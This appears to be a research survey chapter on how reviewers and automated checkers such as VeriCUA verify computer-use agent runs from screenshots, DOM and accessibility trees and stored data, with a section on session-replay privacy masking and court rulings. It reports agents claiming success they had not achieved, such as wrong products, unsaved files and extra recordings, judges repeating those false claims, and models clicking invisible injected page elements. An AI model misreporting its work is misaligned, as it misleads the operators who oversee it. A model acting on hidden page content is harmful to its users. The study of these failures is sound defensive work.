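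In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 225 disagreements between image and page structure from 38 live websites without editing any page. In 160 cases, an element's aria-label or tooltip differed from its visible text. A DOM snapshot contains both strings, so a reviewer can settle these by looking up the text. In the other 65, the crawler saved the DOM and waited before taking a screenshot, and a clock, ticker or counter changed in between.

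These numbers don't show how common disagreements are, because the crawler searched for them and the wait was deliberate. The crawler also skipped any pair in which one string contained the other. This removed many harmless differences, but it would also have removed a "Delete" button with the accessible name "Delete draft".

Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate for Android apps. People who re-annotated a large set of screens judged that 10.6% of the elements in the structure had no valid counterpart on the screen, and that 37.4% of screens had at least one such element. However, two annotators who checked 250 flagged elements for the new study agreed that only 114 were absent, so the 10.6% figure may be too high.

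Sometimes the image is the incomplete record. According to *ScaleCUA* (2025), the page screenshots that Selenium and Playwright take leave out native browser controls. The project modified its screenshots to simulate the missing controls. An operator who does the same should label those images, since they no longer show exactly what the browser drew.

When a page deliberately gives people and software different content, both records can again be accurate, and the difference between them is evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding an element to the page structure that did not appear on screen. When they told two models to click a control with the element's name, the models acted on the added element in 84% to 100% of trials. A reviewer with only the video would see a click on what looked like an empty spot.

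### VeriCUA's evidence rules

VeriCUA, the checker built by Sun and colleagues, labels each piece of evidence before using it. Its rules, published in October 2026, make three distinctions:

| Distinction | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested or asserted | A screen frame, accessibility tree, file or database query that shows the state of the task | The action log, the agent's reasoning and its closing message | Asserted evidence alone can't show that a requirement is met |
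| After or before the action | A frame that shows the result | A frame that shows what the agent was about to do | The earlier frame counts only as a claim about the result |
| Persistent or volatile | A file, a database row or a stored setting | The current screen, the interface tree or the clipboard | On a live machine, confirming a requirement takes persistent evidence |

The program that runs the checks assigns these labels, so the model can't present a screenshot as a file read. The program also rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.

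A reviewer who confuses the frames from before and after an action can reach the opposite of the correct verdict. For example, if the reviewer thinks an image of the empty form was taken after the agent filled it in, they will conclude that the agent typed nothing.

VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. On a live machine, a requirement counts as met after one persistent confirmation and as unmet after two refutations from separate checks. If there is only a recording, VeriCUA audits it up to three times, and a requirement is met only if every completed audit finds attested support. A requirement stays unknown if the evidence doesn't settle it. A run succeeds when every mandatory requirement is met and fails when any is unmet. Otherwise, on a live machine, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

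In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for their checker, Sauron, which has no "unknown" option. If Sauron can't verify a criterion, it marks it as unmet and notes what was missing. This makes sense when the verdict is a reward for training an agent, because unsupported claims earn no reward. For someone investigating a purchase, "unknown" is fairer, since the operator may have failed to record the step.

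VeriCUA's rules rank neither images nor page structure above the other. A frame from after the action and an accessibility tree are both labeled attested, so if they contain different prices, the labels don't show which one to use. The rules also have no label for masked text or for a page that a replay player has rebuilt.

### From question and cause to a record

The table below combines VeriCUA's rules with the known weaknesses of each record, and nobody has tested it as a whole. "Image" means an image captured during the session, and "event target" means the element identified in the browser's click event.

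| Cause | What could someone see? | What received the input? | What value did the page hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different capture times | The image from the moment in question | The event target | The DOM at that moment |
| A covered or off-screen element | The image | The event target | The DOM |
| Content absent from the DOM | The image, which must cover the whole display for native controls | The event target, plus the image for the exact spot on a canvas | Often unknown, though network requests may help |
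| An outdated accessibility tree | The image | The event target | The DOM, or in a desktop program the image |
| Masking | Any record without the mask | The event target | Unknown, because the action log shows only what the agent tried to type |
| A replay error | The image | The node number in the recorded event | The stored events, not the rebuilt page |
| Different content for people and software | The image | The event target | The DOM, including its hidden parts |

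The table has no column for what the program saved because the reviewer needs the stored data to establish that, whatever caused the disagreement. What the agent knew is also a separate question, and the best evidence for it is the saved request to the model. If the preferred record is missing, another record can suggest an answer, but the reviewer should mark the point as unknown unless independent evidence settles it.

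### Three cases

In the covered-button example, the DOM contains "Add to basket", but the screenshot shows the consent banner in its place. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) warns of a similar weakness in accessibility snapshots, which may not reflect the order in which elements are stacked. The screenshot shows that the button was hidden, and the event target shows that the banner received the click. The screenshot and event target can also disagree, as when a transparent layer blocks a visible button, so the table has separate columns for what was visible and what received the input.

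Suppose the screenshot shows €189 and the DOM contains €204. The reviewer has to find the cause of the difference before deciding which record to rely on. If the DOM log records a price change between the two captures, each record was correct when it was captured. If it doesn't, the reviewer should look for another cause, such as a price that is part of an image. Neither record shows what the customer owes, because the order may include delivery or a discount. The reviewer needs the shop's order record for that.

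In the last case, an agent saves a budget spreadsheet and the program displays "Saved", but the new file isn't in the folder. The image and the accessibility tree agree, since both contain the message. They're good evidence that the program displayed it, but weak evidence that the file exists.

The empty folder doesn't settle the question either. VeriCUA treats a file search that finds nothing as weak evidence, presumably because the program may have saved the file somewhere else. The reviewer could also check the program's recent files and online documents. If the file is in neither place, "unmet" is a reasonable verdict.

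Sanayei and colleagues tested automated checkers on a similar fault, which they call a silent write failure. They altered copies of agent runs so that an action left the stored data unchanged, and paired each altered copy with a clean one. A checker's score was its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Two checkers with the full log of each run scored −0.10 and −0.20, so they flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. One of the two was also designed to inspect the stored data, so access alone wasn't enough. Archipelago, which compares the stored data from before and after a run, and Sauron, which checks the log against the stored data, both scored 1.00. The test had only 49 pairs, and the faults were planted, so a perfect score doesn't mean that either system would catch every real failure.

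### Two simple rules

Browserbase's position is roughly "trust the pixels", which works well for questions about what was visible. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge that relies only on screenshots from the original run, without revisiting the website. In one run, an agent reported that WebMD, a health site, recognises burnout as a real medical condition. The screenshots showed only search results such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen. A reviewer who visited the site later might have found the statement on another page and wrongly concluded that the agent had read it there.

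The rule fails when the image is illegible. Zhang and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the screen in 180 test items and left the structure correct. Models given only the blurred image were right 54% to 59% of the time, about as good as guessing. When they were also given the structure, they were right 95% to 100% of the time. Small print in compressed video could cause the same problem.

Trusting the page structure works in the blurring test but fails when the structure is older than the image. Zhang and colleagues gave four models a newer screenshot with an older page structure and asked what the screen showed. The test used the 42 clocks, tickers and counters from live websites that remained after an audit. The models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of cases. With images alone, they answered 94% to 96% of the wider set of website items correctly, so they could read the screen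 well enough.

An instruction to treat the screenshot as authoritative reduced this error in one model, GPT-5.4. The researchers tested the instruction on a separate set of items with deliberately altered page structure. Among the items GPT-5.4 had read correctly from the image alone, it followed the false structure on 51% without the instruction and 5% with it. But the researchers counted whatever the image showed as the correct answer. In the printer shop the image is the older record, so the same instruction could lead a reviewing model to report €189 as the price at the time of the click.

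### When only stored data can decide

Neither rule helps when the question is about something the interface doesn't show. For example, Sun and colleagues describe an Android agent that had to record one video. It reported success, and two automated checkers accepted the run, but the phone's media store contained three new clips. A third checker, VeriCUA, could count them as new because it had a record of the phone's storage from before the run.

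Stored data can also show that an agent succeeded. In another run, the same two checkers decided that the agent had failed to build a playback queue, but the app's database contained the right items in the right order.

A final stored value doesn't show how it was reached. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares real phone apps with simulated copies. In the real Meituan app, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. In one simulated copy, the same tap switches the setting off immediately, yet the copy passes a check of the final value. To tell whether an agent had a chance to reconsider, a reviewer needs images or page snapshots from between the first tap and the change.

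Reviewers need both the stored data and the session record to answer some questions. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, an agent's saved report gave Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved totaled $1,832.48. A reviewer who read only the report would miss the error. Sauron requires any claim of a discrepancy to cite both sources, which is also a good habit for human reviewers.

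An operator usually can't read a live shop's database. The closest substitutes are the server's reply in the network log and the shop's order page, reloaded after the session, though the shop could change or cancel the order later. If the operator saved neither, the reviewer should mark the order's price and delivery address as unknown.

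## How accurately reviewers judge from each record

An operator who can't read a shop's stored data has to rely on what a reviewer can work out from the session record. Several research teams have measured how often reviewers judge these records correctly. Most of the reviewers tested were AI models, and most of the questions were about whether the agent completed its task.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and decision rate

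Suppose a reviewer judges 100 printer purchases, of which 40 really succeeded (the numbers are invented):

| | Purchase succeeded | Purchase failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes it | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewer fails it | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is (30 + 40) ÷ 100 = 70%. Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, or 30 ÷ 50 = 60%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the reviewer passed, or 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is 67% here.

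Accuracy can be misleading by itself. A reviewer who rejected all 100 purchases without looking would be 60% accurate. Precision, the share of approved purchases that were good, matters more to an operator worried about bad purchases, because 20 of the 50 approved purchases were bad.

The decision rate is the share of runs on which the reviewer reaches a verdict from the evidence. A high decision rate doesn't mean the verdicts are right.

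### Screenshots, trees or both

Sun and colleagues ran their checker, VeriCUA, on recorded WebArena runs with three different inputs. VeriCUA used Gemini 3 Flash each time, and WebArena's own checking programs supplied the reference verdicts.

| Input | Accuracy | Decision rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
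| Accessibility trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

Adding trees to screenshots took only 8% more tokens. Accuracy may have stayed the same because VeriCUA uses its initial judgment when it can't reach a verdict on a run. The model makes that judgment in a single pass, normally from the last five frames and the log of the agent's thoughts and actions.

With screenshots alone, about two-thirds of the verdicts were therefore initial judgments. If D is the decision rate, s is the accuracy on settled runs and f is the accuracy of the fallback, overall accuracy is

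A = D·s + (1 − D)·f

Out of 100 runs judged from screenshots, the checker might have settled 33 and got them all right, while the fallback got 47 of the other 67 right. Or it might have got only 22 of the 33 right, and the fallback 58 of the 67. Both come to 80%. Sun and colleagues don't report s and f separately for this comparison, but the formula sets limits on s:

| Input | Lowest possible accuracy on settled runs | Highest possible |
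|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 39% | 100% |
| Screenshots and trees | 73% | 100% |
| Trees | 73% | 90% |

The equal 80.0% scores are therefore weak evidence that screenshots alone are as good as both records together. Given the limits, at least a tenth of the verdicts settled from trees alone disagreed with the reference.

VeriCUA's Android test had no fallback for runs the checker couldn't settle, and the researchers counted those runs as failures. Giving the checker access to stored data raised the share of runs it decided from 45% to 82%. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 90.5% because the checker failed fewer successful runs for lack of evidence. It wrongly passed 3 of 41 failed runs with or without this access.

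The WebArena comparison may also be small. Sun and colleagues don't state its size, but the percentages would fit 60 runs, half of them successful. In that case, the drop from 80.0% to 76.7% would come from two runs.

A larger test used 715 WebArena runs and three simpler judges (models that grade runs). Removing the screenshots but keeping the trees changed the judges' accuracy from 81.3% to 81.1%, from 79.6% to 78.6%, and from 75.4% to 77.3%. So the images added little on WebArena, whose tasks have text-based goals. They would probably matter more for a task like choosing a pin on the printer shop's map.

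Trees alone also used the fewest tokens per settled run (tokens divided by the decision rate), at about 209,000, compared with 336,000 for both records and 709,000 for screenshots alone. An operator who already has screenshots still has good reason to add trees, since they let this checker settle many more runs with few extra tokens.

### How much the agent's own account contributes

In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested how GPT-4o mini judges agent runs when it gets neither record. Six experts labelled the 1,302 runs in the team's collection. The model always received the agent's actions and reasoning and, depending on the condition, the final screenshot, the final accessibility tree, both or neither.

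| Added to the actions and reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |

GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models in the 2026 experiments, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The last row is still informative because the judge came within 4 points of its best precision and 5 points of its best F1 without any view of the page. It didn't do this by passing every run, since in the three largest of the five benchmarks only one agent succeeded on more than half its runs.

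The judge did slightly worse with both records than with the tree alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it, which is plausible for a small model, though F1 differed by only about one point. They also compared trees with screenshots for three other models. All four models recognised more of the successful runs with the tree, with recall 3 to 8 points higher, but precision rose for some and fell for others.

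Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BROWSERARENA*, also found that a judge could do well from text. They asked people to submit web tasks, ran two agents on each task, and had the person choose the better agent or call a tie. They then gave GPT-4o the same choice on 25 of the tasks:

| What GPT-4o received | Agreement with the person who submitted the task |
|---|---|
| Text trace | 79% |
| Text trace and animated images | 68% |
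| Animated images | 48% |

The text trace contains the goals that the agent set itself at each step and descriptions of its actions, so it is closer to an action log with commentary than to page structure. The result therefore doesn't show that reviewers judge more accurately from page structure than from images. The sample is also very small, at 25 tasks. The gap between 79% and 68% is about three tasks. The gap between text and images alone is about eight, which is harder to explain by chance.

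Both experiments suggest that a model can often guess the outcome from what the agent wrote about its own work. These guesses are least useful when the agent is mistaken, which is when an operator most needs a reviewer. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted the agent's claim. Anupam and colleagues found that agents running DeepSeek-R1, a model that can't read images, consistently misreported whether they had closed pop-up banners.

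A judge can also repeat an agent's mistake even when the log contradicts it. Another user in Lù and colleagues' data asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the basket and stopped without buying it, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

### Side effects, repetition and individual clicks

Lù and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying extra products, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress.

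| Added to the actions and reasoning | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall | Repetition: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 7.2% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Both | 6.5% | 31.9% | 28.4% |
| Neither | 7.2% | 76.4% | 67.3% |

At a precision of 7.2%, about 13 of every 14 warnings about side effects are false. Anyone who had to check them all would soon stop reading them. Adding the final screenshot didn't make the warnings more reliable, and it made the judge miss about two-thirds of the real cases.

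The judge detected repetition best when given neither record, so a record that helps with one question can apparently make judgments on another less accurate. This result makes sense because an agent that clicks the same disabled button six times leaves six similar entries in its action list, while the final screenshot shows only where the agent ended up.

None of these questions covers which element a click reached. VeriCUA's instructions for recorded runs tell the model not to require particular clicks, because "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter". Suppose the agent in the printer shop ticks the warranty box by accident, then notices and unticks it. VeriCUA should pass that run, which is reasonable for judging success. But an accuracy of 80.0% on success therefore doesn't measure accuracy on clicks, typed values or the state after each step.

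### Preparing images for a model

A model may judge badly from images because of how it receives them. Nam and colleagues tested this with their EVIDENT benchmark. In their method, a model first writes down what each screenshot shows, including visible text, icons, colours and layout. It matches these notes to the agent's claims and to a list of facts the agent should have checked, and only then gives a verdict.

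The researchers compared this with giving the judge images directly, using the same judge model and the same runs. The figures are agreement with human judgments:

| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes extracted from the screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight images at a time, with text read from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
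| Eight images at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Every input in this table came from screenshots, so page structure played no part in the improvement of 17 to 33 points over the next-best input. Turning images into text can't be credited with the whole improvement either, because the extraction method also divides the work into stages and may use more computing time. Still, the improvement casts doubt on any experiment whose evidence against the pixel record is a model's poor result on raw images.

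Extraction can lose evidence too. In one run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out the relevant visual details, so the later stages couldn't confirm the answer. In another run, a human reviewer accepted an answer based on search results, while two of the judge models required evidence from the city's own alerts page. More complete notes wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, because the reviewers had different standards of proof.

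*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge called WebJudge. It lists the key requirements of the task, describes each screenshot and rates the screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5. It then bases its verdict on the most relevant screenshots and the action history. On live websites, its verdicts agreed with human labels around 85% of the time. Xue and colleagues left out the agent's closing message because they found that it often contained invented claims.

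VeriCUA's screenshot results also depend on such choices. It shrinks frames to at most 1,288 pixels on the longer side and keeps only the last eight images in the model's working context, so early frames drop out during a long investigation. The checker can zoom in on a frame or fetch it again, but each look counts toward a limit.

The choice of judge model can affect accuracy more than the choice of record. Sun and colleagues report that a single-call judge was 57.0% accurate with Gemini 3 Flash and 69.7% accurate with Claude Opus 4.8 on 284 difficult, human-labeled runs recorded as images without trees. That 12.7-point gap is about four times the largest accuracy difference between records in VeriCUA's WebArena comparison.

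### Errors in the reference labels

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the reference verdicts are correct. VeriCUA's WebArena figures use the benchmark's own rule-based checks as the reference. Across the five benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied, such checks marked as successful only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful.

One WebArena task, for example, asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name. A reviewer who passes that run has judged it correctly, but the judgment counts as an error.

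The experts judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena runs successful, compared with 30.8% under the rules, so the two disagreed on at least 24 of every 100 runs. For two of the other agents, the minimum disagreement was only about 4 in 100. Sun and colleagues used newer agents, so these rates may not apply to their data. But if their labels contain anything like this many errors, a 3.3-point difference between records is very weak evidence that reviewers judge more accurately from one than from the other.

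Sun and colleagues checked the reference labels for errors. In 81 of 814 recorded runs from three benchmarks, VeriCUA reached a definite verdict that contradicted the reference label. A second model, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of these runs and with the reference on 20, and gave no clear verdict on 10. This is reasonable evidence that some reference labels are wrong, though the second model was given only the agent's log and up to ten frames.

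Human labels are also imperfect. A second expert labelled one agent's WebArena runs for Lù and colleagues and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases. Anupam and colleagues showed their 25 pairs of runs to a new group of people, whose majority choice matched the original vote on 63.2% of the questions. GPT-4o's 79% from text was higher, so it can't be read simply as the share of questions GPT-4o got right. Most of the human disagreement was about when to call a tie. With ties excluded, the new majority matched the original choice every time.

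### Model reviewers and human reviewers

Models now often agree with people on whether a session succeeded overall. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Mini matched human verdicts on 89% of 128 phone-agent runs. They also compared how well agents did the tasks using screenshots with and without an accessibility tree. Adding the tree, along with commands that depend on it, raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 26% to 52% but lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's from 26% to 16%. This doesn't show how well either model would review a session, but it is another sign that weaker models may struggle with extra input.

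The differences between models and people are clearer in judgments of single steps. For *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each of 305 long desktop tasks. They marked which subgoal each step was for, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then compared these labels with labels from a second person, working independently, and from GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each possible answer, so a rare "no" counts as much as a common "yes".

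| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it for? | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Was that subgoal possible? | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The model was nearly as good as a person at identifying finished subgoals, but much worse at identifying impossible ones. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, and the model in 5.1%. An operator who used this model to find out why an agent got stuck would often get the wrong explanation.

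Wang and colleagues drew each action on its screenshot for both human and model reviewers, because coordinates such as (125, 61) are hard to interpret. The marks seem helpful, but the paper reports no comparison with unmarked screenshots.

None of the experiments described here compares people who had only images with people who had only page structure. Anupam and colleagues' participants always had both the text trace and the animation. Lù and colleagues' experts worked mainly from screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the accessibility tree or the live environment when the screenshots weren't enough. Their labels may therefore favour what was visible in the screenshots, and a judge could score lower for reporting a problem it found only in the tree.

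Results from models may not carry over to people. A model can search thousands of lines of tree text in seconds, but most people would find that exhausting and would rather look at a picture. People would also normally view page structure as a replay that looks like a page, whereas these experiments gave models text trees. None of the experiments tested continuous video. The pixel records were separate screenshots or animations with one image per step, so they would miss the printer shop's warranty panel if it opened and closed between steps.

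A direct test of reviewers' accuracy would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could record the same sessions as video, as DOM replay and as a combined trace, then randomly assign each reviewer to one kind of record. The sessions should include known faults, such as a covered button or a price that changes just before the click. Researchers would take the correct answers from saved event targets and the shop's database. Reviewers would answer questions about each step and about whether the session succeeded, and the researchers would time them.

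A study comparing reviewers' accuracy across kinds of record would need more than 25 tasks. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% four times out of five requires about 290 independent judgments for each kind of record. Detecting a drop of 3.3 points, like the one in VeriCUA's WebArena comparison, requires about 2,400.

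## Commercial session replay and the masking of private data

Website owners reviewed recorded sessions for years before computer-use agents became common. They record for different reasons than agent operators do, but their experience is still useful to operators, especially in showing how much private data a recording can capture.

### What website owners look for

Session replay lets a website's owner watch an individual visit, while ordinary analytics software reports totals, such as how many people visited a page or searched for a product. Clicktale, which sold replay software, promised its customers that they could watch visitors "as if you're looking over their shoulder", according to slides by Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan.

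Site owners use the recordings to find out which parts of their sites work. *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (Rakoff, 2025), a US appeals court opinion, describes heatmaps that show which elements visitors use, how far they scroll and how many clicks each area gets. Developers also use replay to investigate bugs. Bird Eats Bug's *Document Object Model (DOM)* describes a recorder that keeps the last two minutes of activity, so a visitor who reports a fault doesn't have to reproduce it.

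Reviewers often start from signs of frustration. Sentry reports a "rage click" when a visitor clicks at least three times and waits at least seven seconds for the site to respond. It counts only a DOM change or a scroll as a response, so it can wrongly flag a "Download" button that worked. An agent's operator could use the same signal to find runs where the agent got stuck, but would get the same false alarms.

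### How far the precedent applies to agents

A site owner is mostly looking for patterns, so can record just a sample of visits. If a site records 10% of sessions and a broken button affects 50 visitors, the chance that no recording includes the fault is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If an operator recorded 10% of agent runs, there would be a 90% chance that the one run that bought the wrong printer was not recorded. A two-minute buffer could also miss the cause, because the agent may have misread the instruction an hour before anyone noticed a problem.

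A site owner also controls the pages, so its developers can add the class "sentry-mask" to an element that displays a customer's address, and Sentry's recorder will hide the text. An agent's operator can't add classes to a bank's website and may not know in advance which sites the agent will visit. Unlike a site owner, however, the operator controls the browser.

Masking protects different people in website replay and in recordings of agent sessions. On a website, it mainly protects visitors from the site's staff and the replay vendor. In an agent session, the operator may have supplied a card number that appears in the recording, so masking keeps the number from reviewers, hosting companies and anyone who steals the files. Masking also protects people who had no part in the task, such as those whose emails the agent opened.

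Commercial session replay is a good precedent for how to record a page, but a poor guide to what the record can leave out.

### Masking at capture, at storage and at viewing

A recorder that masks at capture replaces private text before it leaves the browser. PostHog's *Privacy controls* explains that the company never receives the masked data. Products differ in what they mask unless the customer changes the settings:

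| Product | What it masks by default |
|---|---|
| rrweb | Passwords |
| Microsoft Clarity | Text typed in fields coded as sensitive, such as passwords and card details |
| PostHog | Text typed in input fields |
| Cloudflare | Text typed in input fields |
| Sentry | Text typed in input fields and all other text, with images blocked too |

Under Sentry's default settings, a replay of the printer shop would show the layout and the clicks but not the prices, €189 and €204. Customers can change this with their own masking function, which could hide email addresses and leave prices readable.

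Masking at storage happens after the data has travelled over the network, but it can catch private data that the browser's rules missed. Sentry offers "server-side scrubbing", which filters private data on its servers, and customers can also delete whole recordings.

When private data is masked at viewing, the stored file still contains the original, and the player hides it from most people. Datadog's *Privacy options* compares this with masking at capture. Datadog's replay masking is permanent, whereas its separate data scanner hides matching values when they arrive but still lets users with the "Data Scanner Unmask" permission view the originals.

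Masking at capture best protects private data if a recording is stolen, but nobody can recover the masked values if they are needed in a later dispute. Masking at viewing keeps those values as evidence but leaves all of them exposed to anyone who gets past the access controls.

### Masking a field and masking pixels

Page structure makes selective masking fairly easy. A password field normally has the type "password", and a card field may have an attribute that identifies it as a card number. A recorder can use these labels to hide the card number while keeping the quantity next to it. The masking rule still applies if the field moves on the screen, because it refers to the element rather than its position.

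Masking rules work only if the recorder can read the element and the developer has described it correctly. Sentry's masking, for example, doesn't run inside a frame whose HTML is written directly into the outer page. Sentry blocks such frames by default to avoid recording them unmasked.

An image has no fields, so a program has to locate the private area in every frame. Suppose a card number stays on the screen for 12 seconds in a video with 10 frames per second. If a detector finds the number in 99.5% of frames, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the 120 frames is

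1 − 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 45%

Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real chance is probably lower, but one readable frame is enough to expose the number.

Page structure can help locate the area to mask. For apps built with the Flutter toolkit, Sentry masks screenshots and replays according to the type of interface element, such as text or an icon button. An agent's operator could similarly read the rectangle of a card field from the browser and black it out in the video. The rectangle has to come from the same moment as the video frame. If the shop inserts a message that pushes the page down by 56 pixels, a box drawn at the old position will completely miss a field 40 pixels tall. Blacking out the whole payment form with a wide margin would be safer, though it would also hide any error message beside the field.

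### The 2017 Princeton study

*No boundaries*, a 2017 Princeton study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, provides the best-known evidence of what replay recordings capture. They used an automated browser to visit the home page and five other pages on each of the 50,000 most popular websites.

The browser inserted a unique marker into each page's HTML, and the researchers searched the network traffic for it, including encoded or hashed versions. On some pages, a third party received a lot of data but the researchers didn't find the marker in it. They visited those pages again and added 200 kilobytes of text. If the amount of data sent to the third party rose by about the compressed size of that text, its script was probably copying the page.

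Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan found services from seven leading replay companies on 482 sites. This is a minimum, because many services record only a sample of visits and could have skipped the test browser. In a later post, *Website operators are in the dark about privacy violations by third-party scripts*, they referred to a published list of 8,000 sites where they had observed replay scripts recording.

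The researchers also built test pages with scripts from six of the companies and examined a number of live sites. They found several kinds of private data in the recordings:

| Data | Why masking failed |
|---|---|
| Passwords | Every service excluded password fields, but some mobile-friendly login forms used an ordinary text field |
| Card details | FullStory masked card fields only if they had a particular attribute, and the Bonobos clothing site sent it the full card number, expiry date and security code |
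| Prescriptions | Walgreens hid the patient's name on the prescription page but not the drug, and the name had leaked on an earlier page |
| Identity checks | Walgreens hid which answer a customer selected, but the recording contained all the answers and the mouse movements |
| Order details | Lenovo displayed payment and delivery details as page text, which none of the tested services masked automatically |

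FullStory received the Bonobos details one character at a time as the customer typed. On another site, SessionCam received a password from a registration form even if the visitor never submitted the form. UserReplay and Smartlook masked a password with text of the same length, so anyone watching could still see how long it was.

The study found these leaks on large commercial sites, including one with strong legal reasons to prevent them. It doesn't show how common they were, since the researchers don't say how many of the 482 sites leaked private data. Some of the cases led to changes. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan report on the website for their 2020 paper, also called *No boundaries*, that Walgreens and Bonobos stopped the practice and that FullStory fixed a bug that leaked passwords.

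Englehardt and colleagues recommended masking every input by default and then allowing values known to be safe. PostHog's *Protecting user privacy* now gives similar advice for any page that could contain sensitive data. It compares masking fields one at a time to "whack-a-mole", because the owner discovers a missed field only by watching a replay that contains private data.

The researchers objected mainly that a site has to recheck its masking rules whenever its pages change. This is harder for an agent's operator, because other companies can change their pages without telling the operator. If the operator masks everything instead, the record may no longer show what the agent did.

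### US court rulings

US courts have not settled when session replay is unlawful. Two appeals court rulings concern the preliminary question of whether a visitor has suffered the kind of harm required to sue in federal court.

In *Popa*, a woman sued Microsoft after its session-replay tool, Clarity, recorded her visit to a pet-supplies site. A trial court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. At most, Clarity had collected her shopping preferences and her street name; masking had removed the house number and postcode. Judge Rakoff compared the recording to a store clerk's watching which aisles shoppers visit.

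Freeman (2026), in *In re BPS Direct*, reached a different result for people who had entered card details. Eight people sued the owners of Bass Pro Shops and Cabela's. The court ruled in May 2026 that the six who only browsed couldn't sue, but the two who made purchases could. It inferred from the complaint that the replay companies had recorded the two buyers' complete card numbers. The court considered recording the numbers without consent a sufficient harm, even if nobody published them. It accepted the complaint's allegations as true for this purpose and did not decide whether the retailers had broken the law.

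Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2026) note in *Third Circuit Holds That Unauthorized Collection Of Credit Card Information* that two federal trial courts in California had ruled the other way on card numbers. Other California rulings depend on the details of the state's wiretapping law. In *Wiley v. Universal Music Investments*, a court ruled on 14 September 2026 that browsing data isn't the "contents" of a communication. The visitors in that case hadn't typed anything, according to Mondaq's *California District Court Draws Critical Line Between Browsing Data And "Contents"*.

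Inside Privacy's *Court grants summary judgment website vendor cannot read session replay data* (2025) describes another ruling, in which the court found that a vendor didn't "read" a life insurance form in transit because the recorded events became readable only after the vendor had stored and reassembled them. A screenshot is readable as soon as the recorder makes it, so the same defence might not work for a pixel record.

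California's legislature has since passed Senate Bill 690, which would limit private lawsuits over website tracking. National Law Review's *Website Tracking Class Actions* gives 30 September 2026 as the governor's deadline for signing it, so an operator with users in California should check whether it became law.

None of these cases involved an agent. An operator that records its own agent is usually a party to the communication, and federal wiretapping law allows interception when one party consents, so the operator is probably in a stronger legal position than a shop that secretly records its customers. However, California requires consent from everyone involved, and an agent may open a chat or mailbox containing messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Laws outside the US may also treat such recordings differently.

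### What masking removes from an agent's record

Cloudflare's masking can hide an agent's mistakes from a reviewer. Suppose an agent should have a printer delivered to 41 Mill Lane but types "14 Mill Lane". The replay shows that the agent filled in the address field, but not what it typed.

The reviewer may still find the address elsewhere. Cloudflare documents masking only for input fields, so the address could be readable if the shop repeats it as ordinary text on the confirmation page. Cloudflare's network log can also contain the request that sent the address to the shop. These copies help the reviewer, but they also leave private data in the session record even when the replay is masked. Sentry omits request contents by default for this reason.

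An operator has to apply the same masking rule to every copy of a private value. A card number could be in the action log, the form field, a screenshot, the network traffic and the saved request to the model. If the operator masks only four of these, a thief can still read the number in the fifth.

Masking can also shift the clicks in a replay, as a missing font does, because an asterisk may be wider or narrower than the character it replaces. Sentry says it has no workaround for this.

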